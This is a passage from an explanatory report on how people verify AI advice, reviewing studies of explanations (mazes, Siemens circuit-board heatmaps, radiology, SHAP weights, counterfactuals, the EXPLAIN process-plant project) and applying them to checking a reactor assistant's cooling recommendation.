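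These sums are right only if people do as well on the AI's failures as on everything else. Usually they do worse, because hard cases tend to be hard for both. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of them and a majority vote of people on 49.9%. If their errors had been unrelated, the model would have been wrong and the majority vote right on about 16% of all questions. The real figure was 8.9%, so perfect checking would have raised accuracy by about half as much as the simple sum suggests.

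### The record of 29 tasks

Fok and Weld tested their theory against published experiments. They listed 29 tasks in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. For each task, they noted whether the explanation let people verify the advice, and whether the person and AI together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Tasks | Did person and AI together beat either alone? |
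|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only the advice and a confidence score |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

The tasks in the 21 failures included predicting reoffending, pricing apartments, spotting fake reviews and treating sepsis. Most of the explanations people saw in them showed which inputs had influenced the model. The five successes used mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions where people could interact with the AI.

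The perfect match is a reason for some caution. Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the studies' results were already public when they did. The successful tasks are also all puzzles or questions with a definite answer, while predicting whether someone will reoffend is difficult with any kind of explanation. To separate the effect of checking from the effect of the task, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only how hard the advice is to check.

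### The maze experiments

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze and had to say which of four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. In some conditions, it also showed its path. When its answer was wrong, that path always went through a wall.

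The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. After some practice, each participant in the first study did either 30 small and medium mazes or 15 large ones, and the advice was wrong for one in five. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong advice that participants accepted.

| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; suggestion alone or with a highlighted path | The path reduced over-reliance in large mazes only |
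| 2 | 340 (170 from study 1) | Path highlighted on the maze or written out in words | Less over-reliance with the highlighted path, in medium and large mazes |
| 3 | 286 (255 from studies 1 and 2) | How plainly the display marked a crossed wall | No over-reliance with the plainest display |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less over-reliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Pay that people would give up to get the explanation | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted path than a written one |

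The second study shows most clearly how the effort of checking matters. A list such as "left, up, right, up" describes the AI's path as faithfully as a line drawn on the maze, but the reader has to trace it square by square. People given the written path accepted about as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. A plant could easily make the same mistake by putting the relevant readings in a paragraph when the operator needs them on a trend chart.

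In the first study, Vasconcelos and colleagues expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes too, but it made no clear difference there. They suggest that those mazes were still easy enough to solve unaided. In the large mazes, the path also made people's final answers more accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the third study's plainest display, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this display, and each received three wrong suggestions. To change the colour, the software itself had to detect that the path had crossed a wall. Plant software can do something similar for a limit it has been given, such as a pump's maximum flow, but it can't mark the point where its own diagnosis went wrong.

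Vasconcelos and colleagues discuss the other limits. Their participants did a low-stakes puzzle for a few dollars, and the explanations were ideal because a wrong answer always came with a visible flaw. The studies therefore show that people check more when checking is easier or matters more, but they didn't test whether anyone can build explanations this good for a chemical reactor.

### Later tests

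An experiment with real AI reasoning supports the same idea. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) gave 125 people step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems. They detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text and between 80.6% and 85.6% with three interactive formats, of which a graph of the reasoning worked best.

Xu and colleagues tested help less tailored to checking. For questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, they showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But people mostly used the help to adopt right answers and seldom to catch errors. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by only 5.3 points, too little to rule out chance, on those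 it had got wrong.

Their analysis of individual answers fits the theory of verification cost. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for instance by pointing to one idea to look for in a long text. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestions as a shortcut and did not check them. However, this experiment did not vary how easy the explanations were to check, as the maze studies did, and its participants had no special expertise.

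Two other experiments from 2026 compared explanations with source material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues found that AI-written explanations made people faster but worse at detecting errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a fact-checking study, people rated the evidence as more useful than the explanations.

### An absurd reason can give an error away

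Ordinary explanations do sometimes help people spot an AI's faulty reasoning. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. In a factory, an inspection model might reject a circuit board and highlight its date stamp as the reason. Neither explanation proves the output wrong, but both are good reasons to distrust it.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025). Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

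Fok and Weld accept that this happens but doubt that it happens often enough to matter. An AI's mistakes usually have plausible reasons. The five possible errors at the hot reactor could each have one, since a hot reactor and a long interval since the last cleaning do suggest fouling. Even when the reason is absurd, the advice may still be right. An inspector who sees that the model relied on the date stamp must still judge the board from scratch, and so saves no time.

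### Explanations can teach people the model's habits

An operator may use the same assistant for years, while most participants in experiments use theirs for half an hour. Over hundreds of messages, the operator might notice that the assistant's explanations never mention the composition of the feed. If that is because the software has no data on it, the operator has learned that a diagnosis of fouling needs checking on days when a new batch arrives. The explanations can therefore help the operator decide which diagnoses to check, even though they don't verify any single one.

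Fok and Weld allow for this, and compare it to photographers knowing that automatic exposure fails in snow. However, the evidence is limited. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used people without relevant expertise, and that few researchers had studied how reliance develops over time.

Learning how a model behaves also takes the right examples. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people watched videos of a software agent and tried to work out what triggered a certain behaviour. One participant, who lacked the clips needed to test a guess, said that even 100 videos would not help "because I need to refute". An operator who sees fifty fouling diagnoses but never hears what the maintenance crew found also lacks the information needed to test a guess about the model.

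### A challenge from decision theory

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute Fok and Weld's claim directly. They start from an ideal reasoner who draws every possible conclusion from the available information. Let *X* be the inputs, *Ŷ* the model's output and *Z* the explanation, and let *R* be the best results such a reasoner can expect. They prove that:

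*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could work it out unaided from the inputs and the output. Explanations can be useful only because real people don't extract everything from the information in front of them. An explanation may help by containing an important fact or by leading people to make better use of other facts. For example, a warning that a model is unreliable during start-up doesn't show whether today's advice is correct, but it may lead an operator to rely on personal knowledge instead. Guo and colleagues conclude that being verifiable is different from being useful.

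The disagreement is partly about words. A path drawn on a maze adds no information to the maze, as the proof requires, but it helps because people can't search as fast as an ideal reasoner. Fok and Weld would say the path makes the answer easier to verify. The start-up warning is a better counterexample, though they could treat it as knowledge about the model that helps people decide when to defer.

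Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Most of the benefit may therefore have had little to do with what the highlights revealed about the review. Guo and colleagues recommend first measuring how well people decide without an explanation, to see whether the explanation contains anything they were missing.

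The proof implies that if the assistant calculates its explanation from the same inputs as its advice, the explanation can't add evidence about the drifted sensor beyond what those inputs contain. The operator has to get any further evidence elsewhere, for example from a second thermometer that the assistant doesn't use.

### Accepting advice without checking it

Sometimes it is sensible to follow advice without checking it. Fok and Weld imagine a task on which a person is 60% accurate and the AI is 99.999% accurate. A person who is unsure should follow the AI. Yet if the AI is wrong that time, researchers would usually score the decision as over-reliance.

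That scoring judges reliance by its outcome. It counts accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice as appropriate, and everything else as a mistake. All three approaches that Raees and Papangelis found in their 22 studies depend on whether the advice was right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines appropriate reliance similarly. Fok and Weld object that nobody can apply the standard until the result is known. It can also count one of two identical decisions as appropriate and the other as a mistake. If a lender cannot tell two loan applicants apart and only one repays, the same advice was right for one and wrong for the other.

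They prefer to judge reliance by expected accuracy. A person relies appropriately by following whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgement or the AI's, given what they know at the time. Suppose the reactor assistant's diagnoses are right 90% of the time and the operator's own are right 70% of the time. An operator with no time to check should accept the assistant's diagnosis. But suppose a new batch of feed arrived this morning, and the assistant has been right only half the time on such days. The operator should then follow their own judgement, even if the assistant later proves to have been right.

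This is fairer to operators, but it is only as good as the estimates behind it. Someone has to count how often the assistant is right, on ordinary days and on unusual ones. And since an operator who always defers is no safeguard, operators still need a rule for when to check. The reasoning about costs and benefits in Vasconcelos and colleagues suggests one. A check is worthwhile when:

chance the advice is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss avoided > verification cost

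A check is worth €200 on average if the advice is wrong 10% of the time, the check reveals half of those errors, and each error caught saves €4,000. That is far more than it costs to read two water temperatures, but far less than it costs to open the heat exchanger and look at the tubes.

### Three claims from a factory

Fok and Weld did not study factories, but their distinctions apply to three claims that industrial AI commonly makes.

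The claim "this solder joint is missing" is close to the question about Einstein's birthplace. A solder joint is a small metal bond that holds a component to a circuit board. If the software draws a box around the place on the photograph, an inspector can look there and check the claim in seconds, which may be why highlighting helped inspectors in an experiment at a Siemens factory. The box lets the inspector catch a false alarm, but when the software passes a board as good, it has nothing to mark. To verify that no joint is missing on a board with 400 joints, the inspector must look at all 400. Boxes will therefore help a factory scrap fewer good boards, but they will do much less to stop bad boards from leaving the factory.

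"This bearing will fail within 30 days" is a claim about the future. A technician can measure vibration, feel for heat or examine the grease, and may find that the bearing is damaged now. These checks can't verify when it will fail, which also depends on load, lubrication and chance. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting crime, where some uncertainty remains however much anyone knows about the case. If the software gives a 70% chance of failure, a bearing that survives doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Only a long record can test it, because about 70 of every 100 bearings left running with that forecast should fail within 30 days. For a single bearing, the planner can verify the present damage but has to rely on the record of past forecasts to judge the prediction.

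The claim that a setpoint is the best one means that no other permitted setting has a lower cost. An explanation of why 46 cubic metres an hour will cool the reactor does not show whether 43 would do so more cheaply. Testing a few alternatives can refute the claim if one of them is better, but it cannot prove the claim, because an untested setting might be better. An engineer could compare all ten possible flows through one valve, but 20 valves with ten positions each have 10²⁰ combinations, too many to compare individually.

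Fok and Weld discuss a maze version of this problem, in which the AI must pick the nearest of three exits. They predict that drawing the path to the chosen exit would not help a person check the choice, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. Even then, the person would have to trust that each path was the shortest. An operator shown an optimiser's three best settings has the same difficulty, because they can compare those three but can't see what the optimiser missed.

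For most decisions, a setting is good enough if it breaks no limit and costs less than the present one, even if it isn't the best. The operator can compare 46 with the pump's limit of 45 before accepting. If a setting passes, the operator can tell from the steam and water meters within a shift or two whether costs went down.

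## Explanations of the model: heatmaps, input weights and counterfactuals

An operator who wants to check AI advice often gets information about the model instead. The screen may colour the part of a photograph that led the model to reject a circuit board, list how much each sensor contributed to a diagnosis, or describe a slightly different situation in which the advice would have changed. Some developers instead use a model simple enough to read directly. All of these can help the operator check a recommendation, but mostly by identifying something in the plant to inspect.

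### Heatmaps

A heatmap is a coloured layer over a photograph that marks the areas most relevant to the model's output. Some heatmaps show influence, colouring the parts of the image where a change would most affect the model's score. Others show anomalies. A model trained on photographs of good products reconstructs the image as it would look if the product were good, and the software colours the places where the two images differ.

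An anomaly map is usually easier to check than an influence map. If the red patch lies on an empty space where a capacitor should be, the inspector can see that the capacitor is missing. An influence map might colour a good capacitor because the model uses it to recognise the type of board. Neither map can reveal a fault the camera can't see, such as a cracked joint underneath a chip.

### The Siemens experiment

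The best evidence that heatmaps help industrial workers comes from an experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers ran it at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Of the 56 employees who took part, six ran out of time and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 had worked for 13.8 years on average.

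Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of circuit boards. Of the boards, 172 were good and 28 had a missing, wrong or faulty component. Workers had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board, and used a screen modelled on the factory's inspection system. Every photograph came with an AI score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They randomly assigned some workers to see only the score and the others to see the same score with an anomaly heatmap.

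| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of good boards that a worker approves and the share of defective boards that the worker rejects. Someone who approved everything would score only 50%, although 86% of the boards were good. The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and workers were no slower with it.

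When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task online with people who had no factory experience, the gain was 6.3 points. The heatmap therefore seems to help mainly by showing people where to look, which doesn't require much knowledge of circuit boards.

The result on wrong AI outputs needs more caution, because there were very few of them. The AI's own rates show how many:

- Defective boards caught: 92.9% of 28 = 26, so it missed 2.
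- Share of good boards approved: 2 × 95.6% − 92.9% = 98.3%.
- Good boards approved: 98.3% of 172 = 169, so it rejected 3.

That makes five wrong outputs among 200. The published percentages also suggest how many workers were in each group. Senoner and colleagues report that 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which fits 19 out of 26 and leaves 22 workers without heatmaps. The 26 then accepted a wrong output in 4 of 130 decisions, and the 22 did so in 15 of 110. Those counts match the published rates of 96.9% and 86.4% for rejecting wrong outputs.

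The difference is too large to be explained by chance variation among the workers, but they all saw the same five AI mistakes. If the AI had also passed a board with a cracked chip and the heatmap had not highlighted the chip, the heatmap might have made more people miss the crack.

### Where the gain came from

Converting the percentages into boards gives a clearer picture of what the heatmap did.

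| Average errors per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved, out of 28 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected, out of 172 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |

Workers who saw only the score made about 13 errors each, whereas following the AI every time would have led to five. They each overruled about 13 correct outputs, compared with about three in the heatmap group. The heatmap reduced the number of wrong outputs each worker accepted by only about 0.5 on average, so its main benefit was to reduce under-reliance.

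This also explains how the heatmap helped workers catch more defects, even though the AI missed only two. A worker who sees a low score but finds nothing wrong after looking over the board for five seconds may well approve it. With a heatmap, the worker knows where to look and finds the missing part.

A simpler way to get some of this benefit might be to tell workers how accurate the AI is. Workers might have overruled it less often, even without a heatmap, if the researchers had told them it was right about 195 of the 200 boards. The experiment didn't test that. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score helped, or by how much.

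Workers with heatmaps let through the same number of defective boards as the AI alone and rejected about two fewer good ones. Whether this improvement justifies five seconds of a worker's time per board depends on what a good board costs.

Defects were also more common than on a real production line, where inspectors may become less attentive because they rarely find anything. Julian Senoner, the first author, now works at EthonAI, an industrial AI company in Zurich, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject. But the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its code, which makes selective reporting harder.

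### Why radiologists caught fewer errors

Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists followed 82.1% of the model's correct outputs with heatmaps, compared with 72.4% without them. But they also overruled fewer of its wrong outputs with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%).

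The AI was again wrong five times, missing two of the seven X-rays with lesions and raising three false alarms on the other 43. The difference between the groups is therefore about a third of an X-ray per radiologist, and it may be chance. If it is real, the most likely reason is that looking at the marked spot is less conclusive on an X-ray than on a circuit board. A person can see whether a capacitor is missing, but a pale shadow on a lung may be a lesion or an overlapping blood vessel, and the radiologist may need a CT scan to tell. A heatmap that marks a real but harmless shadow can make a false alarm more convincing.

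The figures fit this account. Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, missing an average of 0.7 out of seven. Those with heatmaps accepted about 2.5 of the five wrong outputs. At most 0.7 of these could have been missed lesions, so at least 1.8 must have been false alarms. The radiologists had good reason to be cautious, because missing a lesion is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

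User studies summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) found that explanations based on rules and examples often made people rely more on AI predictions, including incorrect ones.

Some factory inspections are more like the radiologists' task than the circuit-board task, because an inspector can't always tell from a photograph whether a faint line on brushed metal is a crack or part of the finish. A factory that plans to use heatmaps should therefore test them on its own ambiguous defects.

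### Input weights

Most plant data are numbers rather than pictures. For numerical data, software often displays input weights, which researchers call feature attributions or feature importance. An example is the 55% for reactor temperature in the earlier explanation of the fouling diagnosis.

A widely used method called SHAP calculates them from Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its ordinary output. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

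φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*. |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*, *n* is the total number of inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output given today's readings for the inputs in *S* and ordinary values for the rest. In other words, the software adds today's readings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when it adds the reading for input *i*.

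Suppose a model estimates the chance of fouling from sensor readings of a reactor's temperature and feed flow. Today the temperature reads 4 °C high and the feed flow is slightly low. Less feed should produce less heat, so the two readings together suggest poor cooling.

| Today's readings that the model receives | Estimated chance of fouling |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Temperature only | 40% |
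| Feed flow only | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

With two inputs there are only two possible orders, so each gets a weight of one half:

φ(temperature) = ½ (40 − 10) + ½ (70 − 20) = 40 points

φ(feed flow) = ½ (20 − 10) + ½ (70 − 40) = 20 points

Together they account for the 60 percentage points between 10% and 70%. Calculating the values exactly takes four runs of the model for two sensors and more than a billion for thirty, so the software usually estimates them from a sample.

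Suppose the temperature sensor has drifted and the reactor is actually on target. With the correct temperature, the model would have estimated a 20% chance of fouling, and the assistant would probably have recommended nothing. The 40 points still accurately describe how the model got from 10% to 70%, and the operator can use them to decide which sensor to check first.

The weights are equally accurate when the real cause is a stronger batch of feed, which the model has no data on. Lambert (2025) distinguishes explaining a model, which finds the variables that influenced its output, from root cause analysis, which looks for the cause in the plant. That cause may also lie outside the period the model flagged; for example, the new batch might have arrived six hours before the temperature rose.

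### Correlated sensors

Readings in a plant tend to rise and fall together, which makes input weights harder to interpret. Suppose a reactor has two temperature sensors, A and B, that always agreed in the past. A model could put all the weight on A, all of it on B or half on each, and it would fit the old data equally well. A weight of zero for B therefore doesn't mean that B's readings are useless to the operator.

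Even for a single model, the weights depend on how the software fills in the readings it leaves out. Suppose a model uses only sensor A and estimates a 10% chance of fouling at normal temperature and 70% when A reads 4 °C high. If the software fills in ordinary values, A gets all 60 percentage points and B gets none, which describes the model correctly. But for a model that uses both sensors, the same method tests combinations that never occurred in the plant, such as a high A with a normal B, and the model's output for those may be meaningless.

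The alternative is to fill in whatever value the other sensor would lead one to expect. A high reading on B then implies a high reading on A, so the output is 70% whether the software supplies A, B or both:

φ(A) = φ(B) = ½ (70 − 10) + ½ (70 − 70) = 30 points

B gets half the credit although the model does not use it. An operator who sees this split may think that two thermometers support the diagnosis. If A drifts, the model will go wrong because it uses only A's reading.

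Explanations are also harder to use when the data change over time. *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (2025) compares one reading in a trend to one pixel in an image, because either may mean little on its own. An operator can do little with a high weight on the 14:05 temperature reading, but may learn something from a highlight over the half hour when the temperature began to rise.

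Methods for weighting inputs also have to be adapted to explain alarms about a whole plant. In *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) adapted eight attribution methods to models that detect unusual plant behaviour. They then used more than 200 simulated attacks on a chemical plant to study what affects the methods' accuracy.

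### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the model's output. For example, "had the feed been 3 °C cooler, the assistant would have advised no change". In symbols, the software looks for an alternative input *x′*:

choose *x′* to minimise distance(*x*, *x′*), subject to *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here *x* stands for today's readings and *f* for the model. Someone has to define the distance, for example by deciding whether 1 °C counts as a bigger change than 1% of feed flow.

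An operator can compare the sensor's accuracy with the change in its reading needed to alter the advice. If the advice would disappear with a reading 0.5 °C lower, but the thermometer is accurate only to within 1 °C, the advice depends on a difference too small to measure reliably. If the reading would have to be 3 °C lower, ordinary measurement error doesn't explain the advice, although a sensor drift of 4 °C still could.

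Counterfactuals are easy to misread as advice about the plant. The sentence about cooler feed describes when the model would change its output, not whether cooling the feed would cool the reactor. The operator would need a simulation or a trial to find that out.

The software may also produce an impossible situation, such as a reactor that cools by 3 °C in ten seconds. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a review of counterfactuals for time series, warns that people may ignore such examples or lose trust in the system. It adds that most research in this area has focused on algorithms rather than on the people who use them.

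A related display compares a sensor's readings with the model's estimate of what they would be in normal operation. It often uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild normal readings. The network tends to rebuild abnormal readings as something closer to normal, and the screen shows the recorded and rebuilt readings as two lines.

*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes industrial data in which one signal went flat while another that normally moved with it kept moving. The explanation showed how the flat signal should have moved, and someone with some knowledge of the machine could easily conclude that its sensor had broken. Correlation between signals makes input weights ambiguous, but here it exposed the fault. The same display could reveal the drifted thermometer at the hot reactor, provided the model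 also receives the second thermometer's readings.

### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. A linear formula has coefficients that a person can read, and a small decision tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions. The reactor's assistant might use this formula:

recommended flow = 40 + 1.5 × (displayed temperature − target temperature)

When the displayed temperature is 4 °C above target, the formula gives 46 cubic metres an hour. An engineer can see that the formula depends on a single thermometer and has no upper limit, even though the pump has one. It also ignores the feed's composition and the neighbouring unit's needs. The engineer only has to find these gaps once, before the assistant goes into use, while an operator would have to interpret a new set of input weights for every message.

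The formula is an exact description of how the assistant works, because the assistant uses it to compute its output. Methods such as LIME instead explain a complex model by fitting a simple one to it, and the fit may be poor.

Few people could follow a decision tree with 500 questions, and a simpler model may give worse advice. For example, the cooling effect of extra water depends on the water's temperature and the deposits in the tubes, so a formula that ignored both would often recommend the wrong flow. A plant should compare the accuracy of a readable model with that of a complex one before deciding whether it has to give up accuracy or readability.

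### What EXPLAIN found in process plants

EXPLAIN was a research project led by the engineering company ABB that ran from 2022 to 2025 with 15 partners in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its teams developed and tested explanations for eight industrial uses, and operators took part from the beginning.

*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a dashboard with 14 control room operators at a Swedish copper mine and a pulp mill. The dashboard forecast an important measure of the process. For the pulp, this was the Kappa number, which indicates how much lignin remains in the wood fibre. The dashboard also showed past readings and the weight the model gave each sensor. The researchers covered the forecast with paper and asked operators to predict it. Only 4 of 13 used the explanations. The others read the sensors they relied on in their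 daily work.

An operator who forecasts the process independently can compare that forecast with the AI's. Reproducing the model's forecast from its input weights may reproduce its mistakes too. But the dashboard at the mine made independent forecasting difficult because it left out sensors that the operators normally checked.

*Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with the same operators. Most did not understand the table of weights at first glance. Those who knew less about AI often thought a heavily weighted sensor was causing the predicted change, and wondered why Kappa was important for predicting Kappa. A past value can predict a future one well without causing it, but operators look for causes because they need to know what to adjust.

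Most operators also thought that the model would adjust the important variables itself, but it only made forecasts. This misunderstanding could be dangerous if someone didn't make a correction because they thought the software was already making it. The weights did help operators decide which sensors to examine first.

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries* (February 2024), Zhang, Methnani and colleagues tested a later prototype for pulp mills with five operators. It added past examples by searching old plant data for the five most similar episodes in which Kappa stayed between 27 and 32, the range around the target of 30. This matched what operators already did in difficult situations, which was to search weeks or months of trends for a similar situation and see what had helped. The examples were not counterfactuals in the strict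 sense, since the software didn't look for the smallest change that would alter the forecast.

Four of the five operators said the examples and input weights together best helped them understand the forecasts, and three preferred the examples for deciding what to adjust. However, the prototype had attached some sensor names to the wrong data. The researchers discovered this too late to correct it, so they warned the operators and asked them to treat the prototype as a mock-up. All five still rated the input weights six out of seven for how understandable they were. People can find an explanation clear even when its labels are wrong, so such ratings are poor evidence that they could use the explanation to catch an error.

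Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard around an autoencoder at the Boxberg power station in Germany (*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*). A ring chart shows how much each signal contributed to an anomaly, based on how poorly the autoencoder reconstructed that signal. Selecting a signal shows its actual and expected trends, and the dashboard also lists similar past anomalies and related alarms.

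Five operators rated the dashboard in interviews of about 15 minutes each, and all gave the ring chart the highest mark. They said it would help them decide where to send a colleague to inspect the equipment. They thought similar past anomalies would be most useful when the logbook recorded what had caused them. The dashboard was meant to help operators tell true anomalies from false ones, but the study collected opinions and didn't test whether they could.

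The EXPLAIN project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, adds that operators, unlike designers, often don't distinguish between a model and its explanation. A confusing display can therefore make them distrust a good model. In the project's circuit board trial, inspectors appreciated a heatmap together with a picture of a correct component. The combination seems useful because the heatmap shows where to look and the picture shows what should be there.

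Some of this work has led to products. ITEA's *Human-centric, explainable AI for process industries*, a summary from the programme that ran EXPLAIN, reports that Viking Analytics has released a vibration-monitoring tool and that Prodrive uses an inspection tool internally. The project produced a lot of evidence about what operators want and misunderstand, but much less about whether explanations help them reject wrong advice.

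### Other recent user studies

Studies from 2026 have the same gap. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), a language model put explanations of manufacturing models into ordinary text. People in both worker and developer roles found the text clear and useful, but the workers' ratings varied more, and unexplained technical terms confused some of them. Participants wanted a short summary first, then the details.

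*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two kinds of warning about a hydraulic press. One gave only a message and an error code, and the other added the cause, an indication of confidence and a recommended repair. Operators had steadier trust and better situation awareness (grasp of the state of the process) with the fuller warning. But only three operators took part, and they saw the same four faults with both kinds of warning, so practice may have affected the results. The benefit may also have come more from the recommended repair than from the explanation.

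Giving people more control over an explanation doesn't necessarily help either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with 64 people who were not AI experts, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Some could choose which inputs the software was allowed to change and how much each mattered. They explored more varied examples than people with fixed settings, but understood the model no better and reported the highest mental demand and frustration. The task was unrelated to running a plant, but an operator in a busy control room would have even less attention to spare for such settings.

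A common complaint about input weights is that they don't tell anyone what to do. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, describes a system that monitors workers' fatigue and identifies chest movement and maximum heart rate as its main predictors. That may interest a data scientist, but a supervisor needs to know whether to give a worker an earlier break. Replacing the weights with instructions would help the supervisor act, but it wouldn't make the system's output any easier to verify.

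### Which errors these tools expose at the hot reactor

The assistant's advice to raise the cooling water flow from 40 to 46 cubic metres an hour could be wrong in five ways. Heatmaps don't apply here because the assistant works from numbers rather than images.

| Error | Input weights | Counterfactual or expected trend | Readable formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature sensor has drifted | Suggest which sensor to check | An expected trend may show the mismatch if the model receives a second thermometer | Shows that the advice depends on one thermometer |
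| Stronger feed is heating the reactor, and the tubes are clean | Don't mention feed composition, which an alert operator may notice | Usually nothing, if the model has no data on feed composition | Shows that feed composition is missing |
| The extra water will cool the reactor less than predicted | Nothing | Nothing | Shows that the formula ignores deposits in the tubes |
| The pump must not exceed 45 | Nothing | Nothing | Shows that there is no upper limit |
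| The neighbouring unit needs the water more | Nothing | Nothing | Shows that the other unit is missing |

The readable formula works best, but only for someone who already knows what it should contain. An engineer who doesn't know about the neighbouring unit won't notice that the formula leaves it out. The operator can catch the pump error without an explanation if they know the limit.

The wrong diagnosis is the hardest error to catch with these tools, because every explanation of the model will make fouling look plausible. Similar past episodes would help more than these explanations, if the episodes came with the maintenance crew's notes on whether the tubes were clean.

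## Checking the inputs and sources behind a recommendation

Explanations of a model add no evidence to the readings it received, so the operator at the hot reactor needs evidence independent of the model. This can come from measurements, which show what the process is doing now, and from documents, which record what people know about the equipment, such as its limits, repairs and operating procedures.

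### Comparing measurements

The quickest check is to look at the raw trend, a chart of a sensor's unprocessed readings over time. A healthy sensor's readings vary slightly. *A Guide to Data Reconciliation*, by the consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates, notes that a stuck sensor shows almost no variation and that averaging can mask this. An operator who sees only hourly averages may miss a stuck sensor that would be obvious on the raw trend.

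A drifting thermometer is harder to spot than a stuck one because its readings still fluctuate. Suppose the displayed reactor temperature has risen by 4 °C over three weeks. A new batch of feed is an unlikely cause, since stronger feed would heat the reactor within hours of arriving. But deposits in the tubes also build up slowly, so an operator can't tell from the trend alone whether the thermometer is drifting or the tubes are dirty.

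Operators can check a temperature reading behind an AI recommendation by comparing it with a second thermometer. Suppose the second reads 4 °C lower than the first, and each has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 °C. The standard error of the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 °C, so the readings are 2.8 standard errors apart. Random error alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 comparisons. One of the thermometers is probably wrong, and operators can use a third reading, such as one from a gauge on the vessel, to find out which.

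If a plant follows the security agencies' advice to use alternative sensors, the second sensor should preferably be of a different type and in a different place from the first. Two identical sensors can age in the same way, and two in the same pocket of the vessel wall can both misread if deposits insulate the pocket.

Calculated values need the same scrutiny. Engineers often estimate fouling from how easily heat passes through the tubes:

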